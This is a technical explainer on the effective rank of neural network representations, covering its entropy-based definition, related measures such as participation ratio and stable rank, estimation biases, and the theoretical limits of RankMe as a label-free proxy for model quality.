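# Effective rank of neural representations and its limits as a proxy for model quality

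## Representations, their rank and the idea of a proxy

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a neural network uses to encode its inputs. Anyone with access to the network's activations can compute it without labels or further training. Researchers mostly use it as a proxy for quality, reasoning that a network that spreads its inputs over many directions has kept more of what distinguishes them than one that squeezes them into a few. This reasoning is partly right, but people disagree about how far to rely on it, particularly when effective rank is deliberately increased.

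### The shape of a cloud of activations

A neural network processes an input in layers of units. Each unit outputs one number, its activation, so a layer with 2,048 units turns a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, which is the layer's representation of the photograph. Stacking the lists for many photographs gives a representation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) used 25,600 rows to measure image models and found that this gave a highly accurate estimate. In work on language models, a row often stands for a single token, which is a word or a piece of one.

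Each row is also a point in a space with one axis for each unit in the layer, and together the rows form a cloud. The cloud may be round, flat, or long and thin. You can't tell its shape by looking at the units one at a time, because two units can carry the same signal. Both may then vary a lot, but the cloud stretches only along the diagonal between their axes.

Singular value decomposition describes the shape by finding the direction in which the matrix extends furthest, then the furthest among the directions at right angles to those already found, until no directions remain. Each direction has a non-negative singular value, which measures how far the matrix extends along it. If the data are centered (every column has mean zero), the squared singular values are proportional to the variances along these directions. The list of singular values from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

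The textbook way to count directions is the exact rank, the number of nonzero singular values. If 1,000 units in a layer of 2,048 merely copy other units, the exact rank should be at most 1,048. The computed rank is usually higher, because computers store numbers with limited precision and rounding turns singular values that should be zero into tiny positive ones. Almost every matrix of real activations therefore has full rank, which makes the exact rank useless for comparing networks.

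One fix is to ignore singular values below a cutoff. A common rule, which Garrido and colleagues describe, sets the cutoff at the largest singular value times the length of the matrix's longer side times roughly 10⁻⁷. With 25,600 rows, that is about 0.25% of the largest singular value. This deals with the rounding, but a direction just above the cutoff still counts as much as the dominant direction, while one just below it counts for nothing.

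### Entropy, and a count without a cliff

Information theory offers a smoother way of counting. Suppose a random process has four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and someone has to identify the outcome by asking yes-or-no questions. The best plan is to ask about A first, then B, then C. This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. For these probabilities, that average equals the Shannon entropy in bits. To calculate the entropy, multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add the results and change the sign. Four equally likely outcomes would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. If A were certain, the entropy would be zero.

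Raising two to the power of the entropy undoes the logarithm and turns entropy back into a count. This gives 2² = 4 for the four equally likely outcomes, 2⁰ = 1 for the certain outcome, and 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36 for the lopsided process. The lopsided process is about as uncertain as a hypothetical process with 3.36 equally likely outcomes.

In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, put singular values in the place of the probabilities. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and undo the logarithm:

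effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Here σₖ is the k-th singular value. Natural logarithms with exp give the same result as base-2 logarithms with powers of two. A matrix whose four singular values are in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1 : 1 has an exact rank of 4 but an effective rank of 3.36, meaning that its spread across four directions is equivalent to about 3.36 equally weighted ones.

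Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that it reaches the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying every activation by the same factor or rotating the cloud of activations doesn't change it. Singular values left over from rounding barely change it, because their shares are so small. Roy and Vetterli give the example of a four-by-four matrix of correlated variables. With no correlation, both ranks are 4. When the correlation between neighboring variables is 0.5, the effective rank is about 3.1, and at 0.9 it is about 1.5, while the exact rank stays at 4.

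Other formulas serve the same purpose and differ mainly in how much weight they give the largest singular values. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, explains that they all describe data by an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

Roy and Vetterli worked in signal processing, on problems where the goal is to find the parameter values that minimize the rank of a matrix. They invented effective rank because it changes smoothly, whereas exact rank jumps between whole numbers and gives an optimizer no slope to follow. Effective rank was therefore meant to be optimized from the start, although its inventors wanted to lower it and people who work on neural networks usually want to raise it.

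### Training, and judging, without labels

Much of that wish comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabeled data using a task made from the data themselves. In text, the task may be to predict a hidden word from the words around it. For images, *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) explains that many methods make two altered versions of a photograph by cropping it or changing its colors, and train the network to give both versions similar representations.

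A network of this kind usually has two parts, a backbone and a projector. The backbone produces the representations that people keep for later use. The projector is a small network of two or three layers on top of it. Researchers compute the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) from the projector's output, then discard the projector after training. Balestriero and colleagues found that using a projector raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, by around 20 percentage points for two well-known methods, SimCLR and VICReg, in training runs of 100 epochs, or passes through the data.

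A network can solve the matching task trivially by outputting the same list of numbers for every photograph. It then matches every pair perfectly but has learned nothing. This is called complete collapse, and every method needs a way to prevent it. SimCLR pushes the representations of different photographs apart, which one would expect to spread them over all the available directions.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the singular values of the covariance matrix of the projector's 128-dimensional outputs on validation images. Some of the singular values had dropped to zero, so the outputs occupied a space with fewer than 128 dimensions, though they had not shrunk to a single point. This state is called dimensional collapse. Jing and colleagues also trained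 a model without a projector, and its representation collapsed, which did not happen in the model with a projector. The projector may be useful partly because the collapse happens in its outputs instead of in the representation.

Effective rank is an obvious measure of dimensional collapse, which matters only because it might make the representation worse. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe. They freeze the backbone, train a linear classifier on its representations and record the accuracy. Since the classifier can only compute weighted sums of the activations, its accuracy mostly reflects information that is already easy to extract from the representation.

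A probe needs labels. Garrido and colleagues point out that the field had been tuning its supposedly label-free methods using labeled accuracy, so nobody could properly tune such a method on a new dataset without labels. In some fields, such as medicine, labels are expensive. There are few other ways to judge these networks. They do not reconstruct their inputs, so they produce no picture that a person could inspect, and the training loss is a poor guide. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026), a study of models that predict in the space of their own representations, explains that each model measures its prediction error in coordinates it has learned, so the errors of two models are not on a common scale. In that study, the run with the smallest error was not consistently the best at planning.

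People who only want to download a model have a related problem, because public repositories now hold so many models that testing every candidate takes too much computation (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026, *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*).

Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, which uses effective rank to judge self-supervised models without labels. They said it should be used to compare only different runs of the same method, because rank is not the only thing that affects performance. They also said that a high rank is necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it. Effective rank is calculated only from the sizes of the directions, not from what varies along them. A tall matrix filled with independent draws from a normal distribution therefore has an effective rank close to the maximum, although its rows have nothing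 to do with any input.

Researchers have since applied the measure well beyond photographs. The planning study reports an entropy-based effective rank between 74 and 111 for 192-dimensional representations. *JetParticle-JEPA* (2026) applies effective rank to a self-supervised model for particle physics and treats a low value as a sign of redundancy.

Papers also disagree about whether a higher effective rank is better. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), which studies the internal states of a language model as it reasons, treats a higher effective rank as a sign of noisy features and a lower one as a sign that the model has filtered out the noise. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) argues that representations which are informative for a prediction task tend to concentrate in a few dominant directions, and uses this to improve them after training. Both conflict with RankMe less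 than they seem to, because a network with one known task can discard whatever that task does not need, while a general-purpose backbone has to serve tasks that are not known in advance. Whether to raise the rank therefore depends on what the representation is for.

### What people do with the number

A proxy is a measured quantity that people use in place of the quality they care about. Effective rank is a proxy for how useful a representation will be. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people select for it or optimize it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that the severity of the problem depends on how much optimization power is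 applied to the proxy, so it makes sense to sort the uses of effective rank by how strongly they optimize it.

The mildest use of effective rank is as an alarm, where a researcher plots it during training and investigates if it suddenly falls. Because the training process doesn't use this number, nothing pushes the network toward a misleading value.

Selecting models by rank puts some pressure on rank as a proxy for quality. Suppose someone trains twenty versions of a network with different settings and keeps the one with the highest rank. This favors versions whose rank is high for reasons other than quality, but the effect is limited because there are only twenty versions and all of them came from ordinary training.

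When researchers add a term for effective rank, or a similar measure, to the training loss, every update adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise that measure. Training can then produce networks that ordinary training would not, including ones where the extra directions in the representation hold noise.

Since 2025 researchers have also used rank-based quantities to shape rewards for language models. In reinforcement learning a model writes answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behavior more common. Whether this applies more pressure than a loss term is debatable, since a loss term acts on the activations more directly. This use comes last because the model writes the text from which the representation matrix is computed. Its score can rise if it represents text differently or if it writes different text, while a network that encodes a fixed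 set of photographs can't change its inputs.

A proxy can fail in three different ways, and arguments about effective rank tend to go wrong when people conflate them.

The proxy may predict poorly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with skill, and the tallest candidates will on average be less skilled than one would predict from their height. Arputharaj and colleagues found that RankMe's correlations with accuracy across 260 vision models were mild to moderate at best. They suggest this is because effective rank counts every direction with high variance, including directions that carry no information about the classes.

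A proxy can predict the target well without influencing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers run long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a well-chosen learning rate might raise both effective rank and accuracy, in which case raising the rank by other means would not improve accuracy. Such a proxy still works as a warning sign while the common cause stays in place, but adding it to the loss would not improve the model. A correlation between rank and accuracy, however strong, cannot rule this out. That takes an experiment that changes the rank while holding the other causes of accuracy fixed.

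Optimizing for rank can decouple it from the capability it stands for, even when the link between them is causal. Raising the rank improves the model until optimization carries the network outside the range where the link holds. After that, the rank keeps rising while the capability stalls or falls. A survey of ordinary trained models would probably miss this, since few of them are outside that range. To detect it, an experimenter has to measure both rank and capability during the optimization, and keep optimizing after the capability stops improving.

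## The measures, computed on one example

Tracking rank during optimization requires choosing a formula. Researchers use at least six, two of them under the same name, and different formulas can give different answers about which of two networks has the higher rank. The spectrum from the previous section shows how the choice of formula matters. It comes from a centered representation matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 8. Their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 22. The largest direction therefore accounts for half of the sum of the singular values, but 16/22, or 73%, of the variance.

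| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of nonzero singular values | 4 |
| Threshold rank at 99% | leading singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum | 4 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of 4/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 3.36 |
| Effective rank on squared values | exponential of the entropy of 16/22, 4/22, 1/22, 1/22 | 2.28 |
| Participation ratio | 22² / (16² + 4² + 1² + 1²) | 1.77 |
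| Stable rank | 22 / 16 | 1.38 |

The threshold rank depends heavily on the threshold. The first three singular values make up 87.5% of the sum, so a 99% threshold requires all four, but an 85% threshold requires only three. Statisticians often apply the threshold to the variance instead. Del Giudice lists keeping 80% or 90% of the variance among the simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb. Both thresholds give a rank of 2 here, because the two largest directions hold 20/22, or about 91%, of the variance.

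The participation ratio, popular in neuroscience, is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count, which hardly changes if a matrix gains a direction with a tiny variance.

### One formula with an adjustable order

Four of the six measures come from a single formula. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi generalized Shannon's entropy by adding a parameter called the order, q. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the exponential of the Rényi entropy is

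D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0, every nonzero share becomes 1, so the sum counts the nonzero directions and gives the exact rank, 4. With q = 1, the exponent involves division by zero, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is 2.28 here.

With q = 2, the formula becomes 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. The sum is the probability that two directions drawn independently, with the shares as probabilities, are the same. For this spectrum, that probability is about 0.57 and the participation ratio is about 1.77. As q goes to infinity, the largest share dominates and the formula approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank, which is 1.38 here.

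Raising the order thus gives more weight to the largest direction and never raises the result. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this for orders 1 and 2 and notes that the two results are the same when all nonzero variances are equal.

*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (Thépaut and Verzelen, 2021) gives two versions of the family, one using the squared singular values and one using the singular values themselves. The unsquared version gives 4, 3.36, 2.91 and 2 for orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank of a matrix is the order 1 member of the unsquared version.

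The choice of order can reverse a comparison. A second matrix, with singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0, has a rank of exactly 2 under every measure in both families. The first matrix has a higher effective rank, whether computed on the singular values (3.36) or their squares (2.28), but a lower participation ratio (1.77) and stable rank (1.38). Two researchers using different measures could therefore disagree about which of two networks had collapsed more, without either making a mistake.

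Del Giudice recommends order 1 for general use and order 2 for a more cautious estimate, and he advises against order infinity. He compares three spectra, each with a largest variance of 2 and a total variance of 4. The remaining variance is spread over one, two or three other directions, but order infinity gives 2.00 for all three spectra.

Noise is a reason to prefer order 2. Thépaut and Verzelen argue that whole-number orders from 2 upward, applied to squared singular values, are easier to estimate from a single noisy matrix than other orders, including the Shannon version. They require only sums of even powers of the singular values. These sums are polynomials in the matrix entries, so they have simple unbiased estimators. Measures that are more sensitive to weak directions are harder to estimate when the data are noisy.

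### Von Neumann entropy, and two versions of RankMe

Some papers describe effective rank in terms of von Neumann entropy. In quantum mechanics, a density matrix describes the state of a system. It has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries sum to one. Its von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. Dividing a covariance matrix by the sum of its diagonal entries produces a matrix with the same two properties, and its eigenvalues are the shares of variance. This link to quantum mechanics is purely mathematical. For the example, the von Neumann entropy is 0.82 (using natural logarithms), and its exponential is 2.28.

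*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) defines its measure this way and calls it RankMe, but the RankMe of Garrido and colleagues uses unsquared singular values. Values from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. For the matrix here, the first definition gives 2.28 and the second gives 3.36.

Both papers cite Roy and Vetterli, and both are consistent with their definition of effective rank, which applies to any nonzero matrix. The definition gives the unsquared version when applied to the representation matrix and the squared version when applied to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are variances. Both versions are still in use. *OpticalRec* (2026), on recommendation systems, normalizes the singular values themselves, while *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), on classifying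 patterns of brain connectivity, normalizes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.

There is a mild theoretical argument for squaring. Roy and Vetterli use an older result by Campbell to interpret effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions. If R independent random vectors have variances along four axes in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1 : 1, multiplying their components together in every combination gives an object with 4^R dimensions. For large R, about 3.36^R coefficients are enough to approximate it with vanishing error, an average of 3.36 per vector.

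This argument uses the singular values as variances. For real activations, the squared singular values fill that role, so the same reasoning would give 2.28 significant dimensions for the example. The unsquared version still has a practical advantage if weak directions matter, because squaring shrinks their shares. In the example, squaring reduces the combined share of the two weakest directions from 25% to 9%.

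### Slopes, peaks and nearest neighbors

Some other label-free measures appear alongside effective rank but do not average over the spectrum in the same way.

In *α-ReQ*, Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) measure how quickly the spectrum falls. They observe that the variances in trained networks roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−α). To estimate α, they plot the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of i and fit a straight line, whose slope is −α. A large α means the variance is concentrated in a few directions, and an α of zero means it is equal in all of them.

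Unlike effective rank, α is not a count, and Agrawal and colleagues argue that the best representations have an α close to 1, not one as high or as low as possible. Using α also assumes that the spectrum follows a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fitted uncollapsed projector outputs well but failed on collapsed ones, where measuring the spread matters most.

Even without collapse, the estimate of α depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. Fitting all four points of the example gives α ≈ 2.16, while leaving out the last point gives 2.47. Four points are far too few for a reliable fit, but longer spectra have the same problem. Arputharaj and colleagues normally fitted the line from the tenth variance to a point nine-tenths of the way down the list. Ending the fit halfway down instead reversed the sign of α's correlation with accuracy on a dataset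 of flowers.

NE-Sum, which He and Ozay introduced in 2022, divides the sum of the variances by the largest one. Arputharaj and colleagues point out that it equals the stable rank if the representations are centered, so the example's NE-Sum is 1.38. NE-Sum depends only on the largest direction's share of the variance, so unlike an entropy measure, it doesn't change when variance moves from one weak direction to another.

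Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the data occupy. Papers on neural networks often estimate it with TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to the nearest. If the points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the ratio μ has probability density d·μ^(−(d+1)), and the maximum-likelihood estimate of d is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratios. On a line, the second neighbor is typically about 2.7 times as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is only about 11% farther away, because volume grows much faster with distance.

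The example's singular values don't determine its intrinsic dimension, which depends on where the points lie. Points filling a solid ellipsoid with these proportions have an intrinsic dimension of 4, while points along a thin curve winding through the same four directions can have the same spectrum but an intrinsic dimension of 1. Del Giudice therefore treats effective and intrinsic dimension as measures of different properties, and either can be larger.

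Nearest-neighbor estimates can also be inaccurate. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN substantially overestimated the dimension of noisy artificial data, and Arputharaj and colleagues note that it moderately underestimates dimensions above 20. People who use TwoNN to judge networks usually hope for a low value, while RankMe's users want a high one.

### Preparing the matrix

Even with an agreed formula, the result depends on how a researcher builds the matrix.

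Centering can matter more than the choice between orders. Suppose every representation in the example also contains the same offset, in a fifth direction, which contributes a singular value of 40. The offset carries no information about the input, but without centering it lowers the effective rank from 3.36 to 1.92 and the squared version from 2.28 to 1.09.

Li and colleagues assume centered data, while the RankMe formula has no centering step. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each column's mean, which isolates how the network responds to different inputs, from subtracting each row's mean, which is used to study the units. The two methods generally give different dimensions.

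The number of inputs sets a limit as well, since a matrix with 50 rows cannot have a rank above 50. The bias begins well before that limit. A small sample exaggerates the differences between variances, making the largest too large and the smallest too small, so the measured dimension is usually too low. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived an approximate law:

1/measured ≈ 1/inputs + 1/units + 1/true

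Here "true" means the value for infinitely many inputs and units. The law assumes that the data are centered, that the rows have similar lengths, and that the columns do too. Researchers can record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so only the sampling of inputs introduces error. If the layer's participation ratio with unlimited inputs were 100, then under this law 48 inputs would give about 32, 483 inputs about 83, and 25,600 inputs 99.6.

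Chun and colleagues also worked out a correction. The participation ratio's numerator and denominator are both averages of products of activations, and the bias comes from products that repeat an input or unit. Averaging only over products of distinct inputs and units removes the bias from the numerator and denominator, though dividing one by the other still leaves a small error. In tests on brain recordings and the language model Llama 3, the corrected ratio changed much less with sample size than the uncorrected one.

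Effective rank needs large samples too. Garrido and colleagues found that for 2,048-dimensional outputs, 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final value. A rank based on a cutoff converged faster, since it is less sensitive to the exact sizes of the singular values. Across their models the two ranks had a correlation of 0.99, but on images from a new dataset the cutoff rank stayed almost the same while the entropy-based effective rank fell by around 50%, probably because features rarer in the new images had smaller singular values without disappearing.

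Noise can have the opposite effect and raise the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the participation ratio of a table in which each row is a token's average internal state over many contexts. Errors in these averages add roughly the same variance in every direction. Adding 2 to each variance in the example turns 16, 4, 1 and 1 into 18, 6, 3 and 3, which raises the participation ratio from 1.77 to 2.38. In that study, the variance behind these errors differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, and better models had more of it. An uncorrected comparison could therefore make the better models look higher-dimensional than they were. The study corrected for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between them, since errors in separate halves should not be correlated.

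The choice of layer matters because rank changes with depth. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio of Llama 3's representations rose toward the middle layers and then fell. When computed from only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected values were much too low but followed the same general pattern across layers. Comparisons within one study can therefore still be valid when bias makes the absolute numbers useless.

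With language models, researchers must also decide which tokens become rows. Li and colleagues use the last token of each of 15,000 sequences, partly because the model predicts the next token from it and partly because its representation can draw on all the earlier text. The rank then reflects differences between sequences. Using every token adds differences between positions within a sequence, and using only the tokens of a single answer leaves just the differences within that answer. If a model wrote answers that were each varied but very similar to one another, its rank would be high when computed from the tokens of one answer and low when computed from the last tokens of many answers.

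In self-supervised image models, effective rank can be computed on the outputs of either the projector or the backbone. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the projector's outputs, although they wanted to predict how useful the backbone would be. Arputharaj and colleagues used the backbone's outputs, because public repositories usually don't include the projector. Results from one don't automatically apply to the other.

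When Garrido and colleagues trained models on the wildlife collection iNaturalist with an 8,192-dimensional projector, some of the projector's output ranks exceeded 2,048, the width of the backbone. They treated any rank above 2,048 as 2,048. Higher ranks are possible because a nonlinear projector can bend a 2,048-dimensional surface into additional directions, but it cannot add independent coordinates to the surface.

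### Spectral shape and width

Wide layers can reach higher ranks than narrow ones, so some researchers divide the rank by the width. The example's effective rank of 3.36 then becomes 0.84. The divided value measures the fraction of available directions that the layer uses. By this measure, a layer with 1,000 units and a rank of 500 scores higher than a layer with 4,000 units and a rank of 1,000, even though the wider layer uses twice as many directions.

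Arputharaj and colleagues tested several measures on artificial spectra, so that differences between architectures or datasets could not affect the results. They made the variances follow a power law, varied α from −2 to 2 and the width from 100 to 5,000, and sorted each spectrum from largest to smallest. A positive α gives a spectrum that falls steeply from the start, while a negative α, after sorting, gives a long, nearly flat stretch followed by a sharp drop. Real backbones with about 1,000 units had spectra of the second shape.

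Arputharaj and colleagues found that RankMe, computed from unsquared singular values, and NE-Sum both peaked at α = 0, where all directions have equal variance. Near this peak NE-Sum changed quickly and RankMe changed little, so RankMe is poor at distinguishing between nearly flat spectra. They also tested the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, which is 4 in the example. It responded strongly to extreme spectra but barely at all near α = 0. They conclude that none of these measures is equally sensitive across the whole range.

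For α at or below zero, RankMe and NE-Sum grew in proportion to width, so dividing by width made networks of different sizes comparable. For positive α they grew more slowly than width, and the division overcorrected. The formulas show how much this depends on the measure. For α = 1, the value that α-ReQ favors, they give:

| Measure | Width 100 | Width 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 84 | 3,820 |
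| Effective rank on squared values | 40 | 487 |
| Participation ratio | 16 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 5.2 | 9.1 |

Both columns describe the same power law. After division by width, the effective rank falls only from 0.84 to 0.76, but the stable rank falls from 0.052 to 0.0018, so by that measure the wider network would look almost thirty times worse. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) shows more generally that such measures can grow in proportion to the size of the matrix, grow more slowly, or not grow at all, depending on the shape of the spectrum. Dividing by width therefore cannot remove its effect in every case.

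The table also shows that the measures can differ widely at realistic sizes. At a width of 5,000, this representation uses most of its directions by one standard measure and has a rank of about nine by another.

### Activations and weights

All these formulas also work on a network's weight matrices, which hold the numbers that training adjusts. A weight matrix is the same for every input, so its rank describes a transformation the network can apply. The rank of the activations describes what happens to a particular set of inputs and can change with them.

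Multiplying a representation matrix by a weight matrix cannot give a result with a higher exact rank than either, but effective rank doesn't obey this rule. Suppose a layer multiplies the example's four directions by 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1. The weight matrix has an effective rank of 3.54 and the input has one of 3.36, but the uneven weights cancel the unevenness of the input, so all four singular values of the output are 1 and its effective rank is 4. Conversely, weights with an even spectrum would leave a collapsed input just as collapsed. Nonlinear operations between layers further weaken the connection between the effective rank of the weights and that of the representations.

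In some networks, the weights are still a useful substitute for the activations. In DINO, a self-supervised method, the final projector layer compares each image with a set of learned prototypes, which are stored as the layer's weights. Garrido and colleagues found that the prototypes and the activations just before them had both collapsed, though to different degrees. Choosing the training settings by the rank of either led to nearly the same accuracy, and using the prototypes avoided running any images through the network.

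## What theory says rank can and cannot guarantee

Garrido and colleagues support RankMe with experiments and a short mathematical argument. The argument shows that a representation with too few directions limits what a linear probe can learn from it. It does not show that extra directions make a representation better. Strictly speaking, it also applies to exact rank, which RankMe does not measure.

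### The argument for RankMe

Suppose 1,000 photographs fall evenly into ten classes. Their one-hot labels form a matrix with one row per photograph and one column per class. Each row has a 1 in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The matrix has ten singular values, each equal to 10.

A linear probe produces a matrix of the same shape, which holds its score for every class on every photograph. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem limits how closely any matrix P of rank R can approximate the label matrix Y:

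‖Y − P‖² ≥ σ_(R+1)² + σ_(R+2)² + …

The left side is the total squared error. The right side is the sum of the squared singular values of Y after the R largest. If the scores have rank 4, six singular values remain and the error is at least 600, compared with 1,000 for a probe that always outputs zero. The bound reaches zero only at rank 10.

A linear probe can't make up for a representation's low rank by transforming it. The probe's scores are ZW + 1bᵀ, where Z is the representation matrix, W holds the probe's weights, 1 is a column of ones, and b holds the biases, the constants added to each class's score. Multiplying by W cannot raise the exact rank, and adding the biases raises it by at most one, so a representation of rank 3 gives scores of rank 4 at most. Garrido and colleagues omit this extra rank from their final error bound, which makes little difference for representations with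 hundreds of directions.

For classification, they also cite Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem, which counts the ways a flat boundary can split a set of points into two classes. Four points have 16 possible labelings. If the points lie on a line, a threshold can produce 8 of them. If they are the corners of a square, a straight line can produce 14, and the two exceptions put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class. In three dimensions, a plane can produce all 16 if the points don't all lie in one plane. Higher rank therefore makes a random labeling more likely to be separable.

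Garrido and colleagues conclude from these results that the maximum training accuracy of a linear probe increases with the rank of the representation. For classification, this maximum levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

Adding a direction to an existing representation cannot make the best training fit worse, because the probe can give the new direction a weight of zero. But when comparing two different networks, one representation rarely contains the other. In that case the argument only compares upper bounds on fit, and the network with the higher bound may fall much further short of it.

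Rank also limits accuracy less tightly than it limits squared error. If the ten classes are spaced equally around a circle, with every photograph of a class at the same point, the representation has rank 2. The best least-squares probe then leaves 70% of the squared size of the labels unexplained, which is exactly the minimum for rank 2 plus a bias. The probe still gives the correct class the highest score every time, so its accuracy is 100%. With real photographs, neighboring classes on the circle would overlap and more dimensions would help, but the theorem doesn't determine how many.

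Cover's theorem is limited in a different way, because it describes random labels. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate half of all random labelings of 4,098 points, but practically none for a million points. Probes succeed on a million photographs because the real labels are related to the pictures, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

The most serious gap is between exact and effective rank. Most real representation matrices have full exact rank, as *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) also notes, so the bound is of little use for them unless there are more classes than units. Effective rank never exceeds exact rank, so a high RankMe score shows that the necessary directions exist, but a low score doesn't show that they are missing. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of one millionth has an effective rank of about 1.015. Its exact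 rank is 1,000, and a probe with perfect precision and no limit on the size of its weights could use every direction.

People mostly use RankMe to reject models with low scores, but the theorem alone doesn't justify this. They also need a reason to think that weak directions are hard to use. Noise, a penalty on large weights or a short training run is often a good reason.

### From training accuracy to the backbone

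The proposition concerns the training accuracy of a probe on the projector's outputs. Practitioners care about the backbone's performance on new data, often from another dataset. Garrido and colleagues connect the two with three assumptions, which they checked on their own models.

RankMe assumes that linear probes do not overfit, so that higher training accuracy brings higher test accuracy. In the paper's models, the two were highly correlated across datasets. RankMe also assumes that accuracy on the projector's outputs rises and falls with accuracy on the backbone's, which was almost always the case. Finally, it assumes that a model with a higher rank on its pretraining data also has a higher rank on other data. The correlations between these ranks exceeded 0.99, although the relationship was looser for a dataset of car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

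All three are regularities in a particular set of models, and any of them could fail in others. The link between projector and backbone looks the most fragile. In the SimCLR model that Jing and colleagues studied, the projector's outputs had collapsed while the backbone's representation had not. Changing only the projector's last layer could also raise the rank of the outputs without changing the backbone.

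### Three representations of known quality

Random numbers are the simplest example of features with high effective rank and no information about the labels. A matrix of 25,600 rows and 2,048 columns, filled with independent draws from a normal distribution, has an effective rank of about 2,027, or 99% of the maximum. The rank bound allows a perfect fit to the labels, but a least-squares probe would explain only about 8% of their variance on its own training data, because 2,048 adjustable weights can fit about that share of the variance in any 25,600 values by chance. On new inputs from ten balanced classes, a probe trained on these features would be right 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

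A self-supervised loss would rule out this particular network, which would give unrelated representations to two crops of the same photograph. The loss might not rule out a network that memorized an arbitrary code for each photograph and assigned it to every crop of that photograph.

*LiDAR* (2023) solves part of this problem. It treats the altered versions of one photograph as a class and compares variation between photographs with variation among versions of the same photograph. It computes the entropy-based effective rank of the resulting matrix, so directions that do not help with the matching task contribute little to the rank. A memorized code would still score well because it is consistent across versions.

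Now suppose a network outputs the correct one-hot code for each of the ten classes. Its effective rank is 10, or 9 after centering, and a probe's accuracy is 100%. This agrees with the proposition, since accuracy levels off at 10. But someone choosing between the two networks by RankMe would pick the one that outputs random numbers, because its score is about 200 times higher. The one-hot code can still fail when the task changes. If one of the classes is "dog", every dog gets the same representation, so no probe can recover its breed.

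A third test is the previous section's rescaling of the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 to four equal ones, which raised the effective rank by 19%, from 3.36 to 4, without changing the information in the representation. An unregularized linear probe makes exactly the same predictions before and after the rescaling, on both old and new inputs, because it can adjust its weights to compensate.

The rescaling does matter for other probes. Ridge regression, a common regularized probe, penalizes the squared weights with strength λ. Along a direction with singular value σ, it keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the signal that an unregularized probe would find. With λ = 1, it keeps 94% along the strongest direction of the example, 80% along the next and 50% along the two weakest. If all four singular values are equal and the total variance is still 22, it keeps 85% along each. Garrido and colleagues see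 RankMe's sensitivity to evenness as an advantage, because an even spectrum makes probes easier to train.

### Alignment between the task and the strong directions

Evening out the spectrum helps a ridge probe when the labels vary along the weak directions, because the probe then keeps 85% of the signal instead of 50%. If the labels vary along the strongest direction, the probe keeps 85% instead of 94%, and it also picks up more of the weak-direction noise that the ridge penalty had been suppressing.

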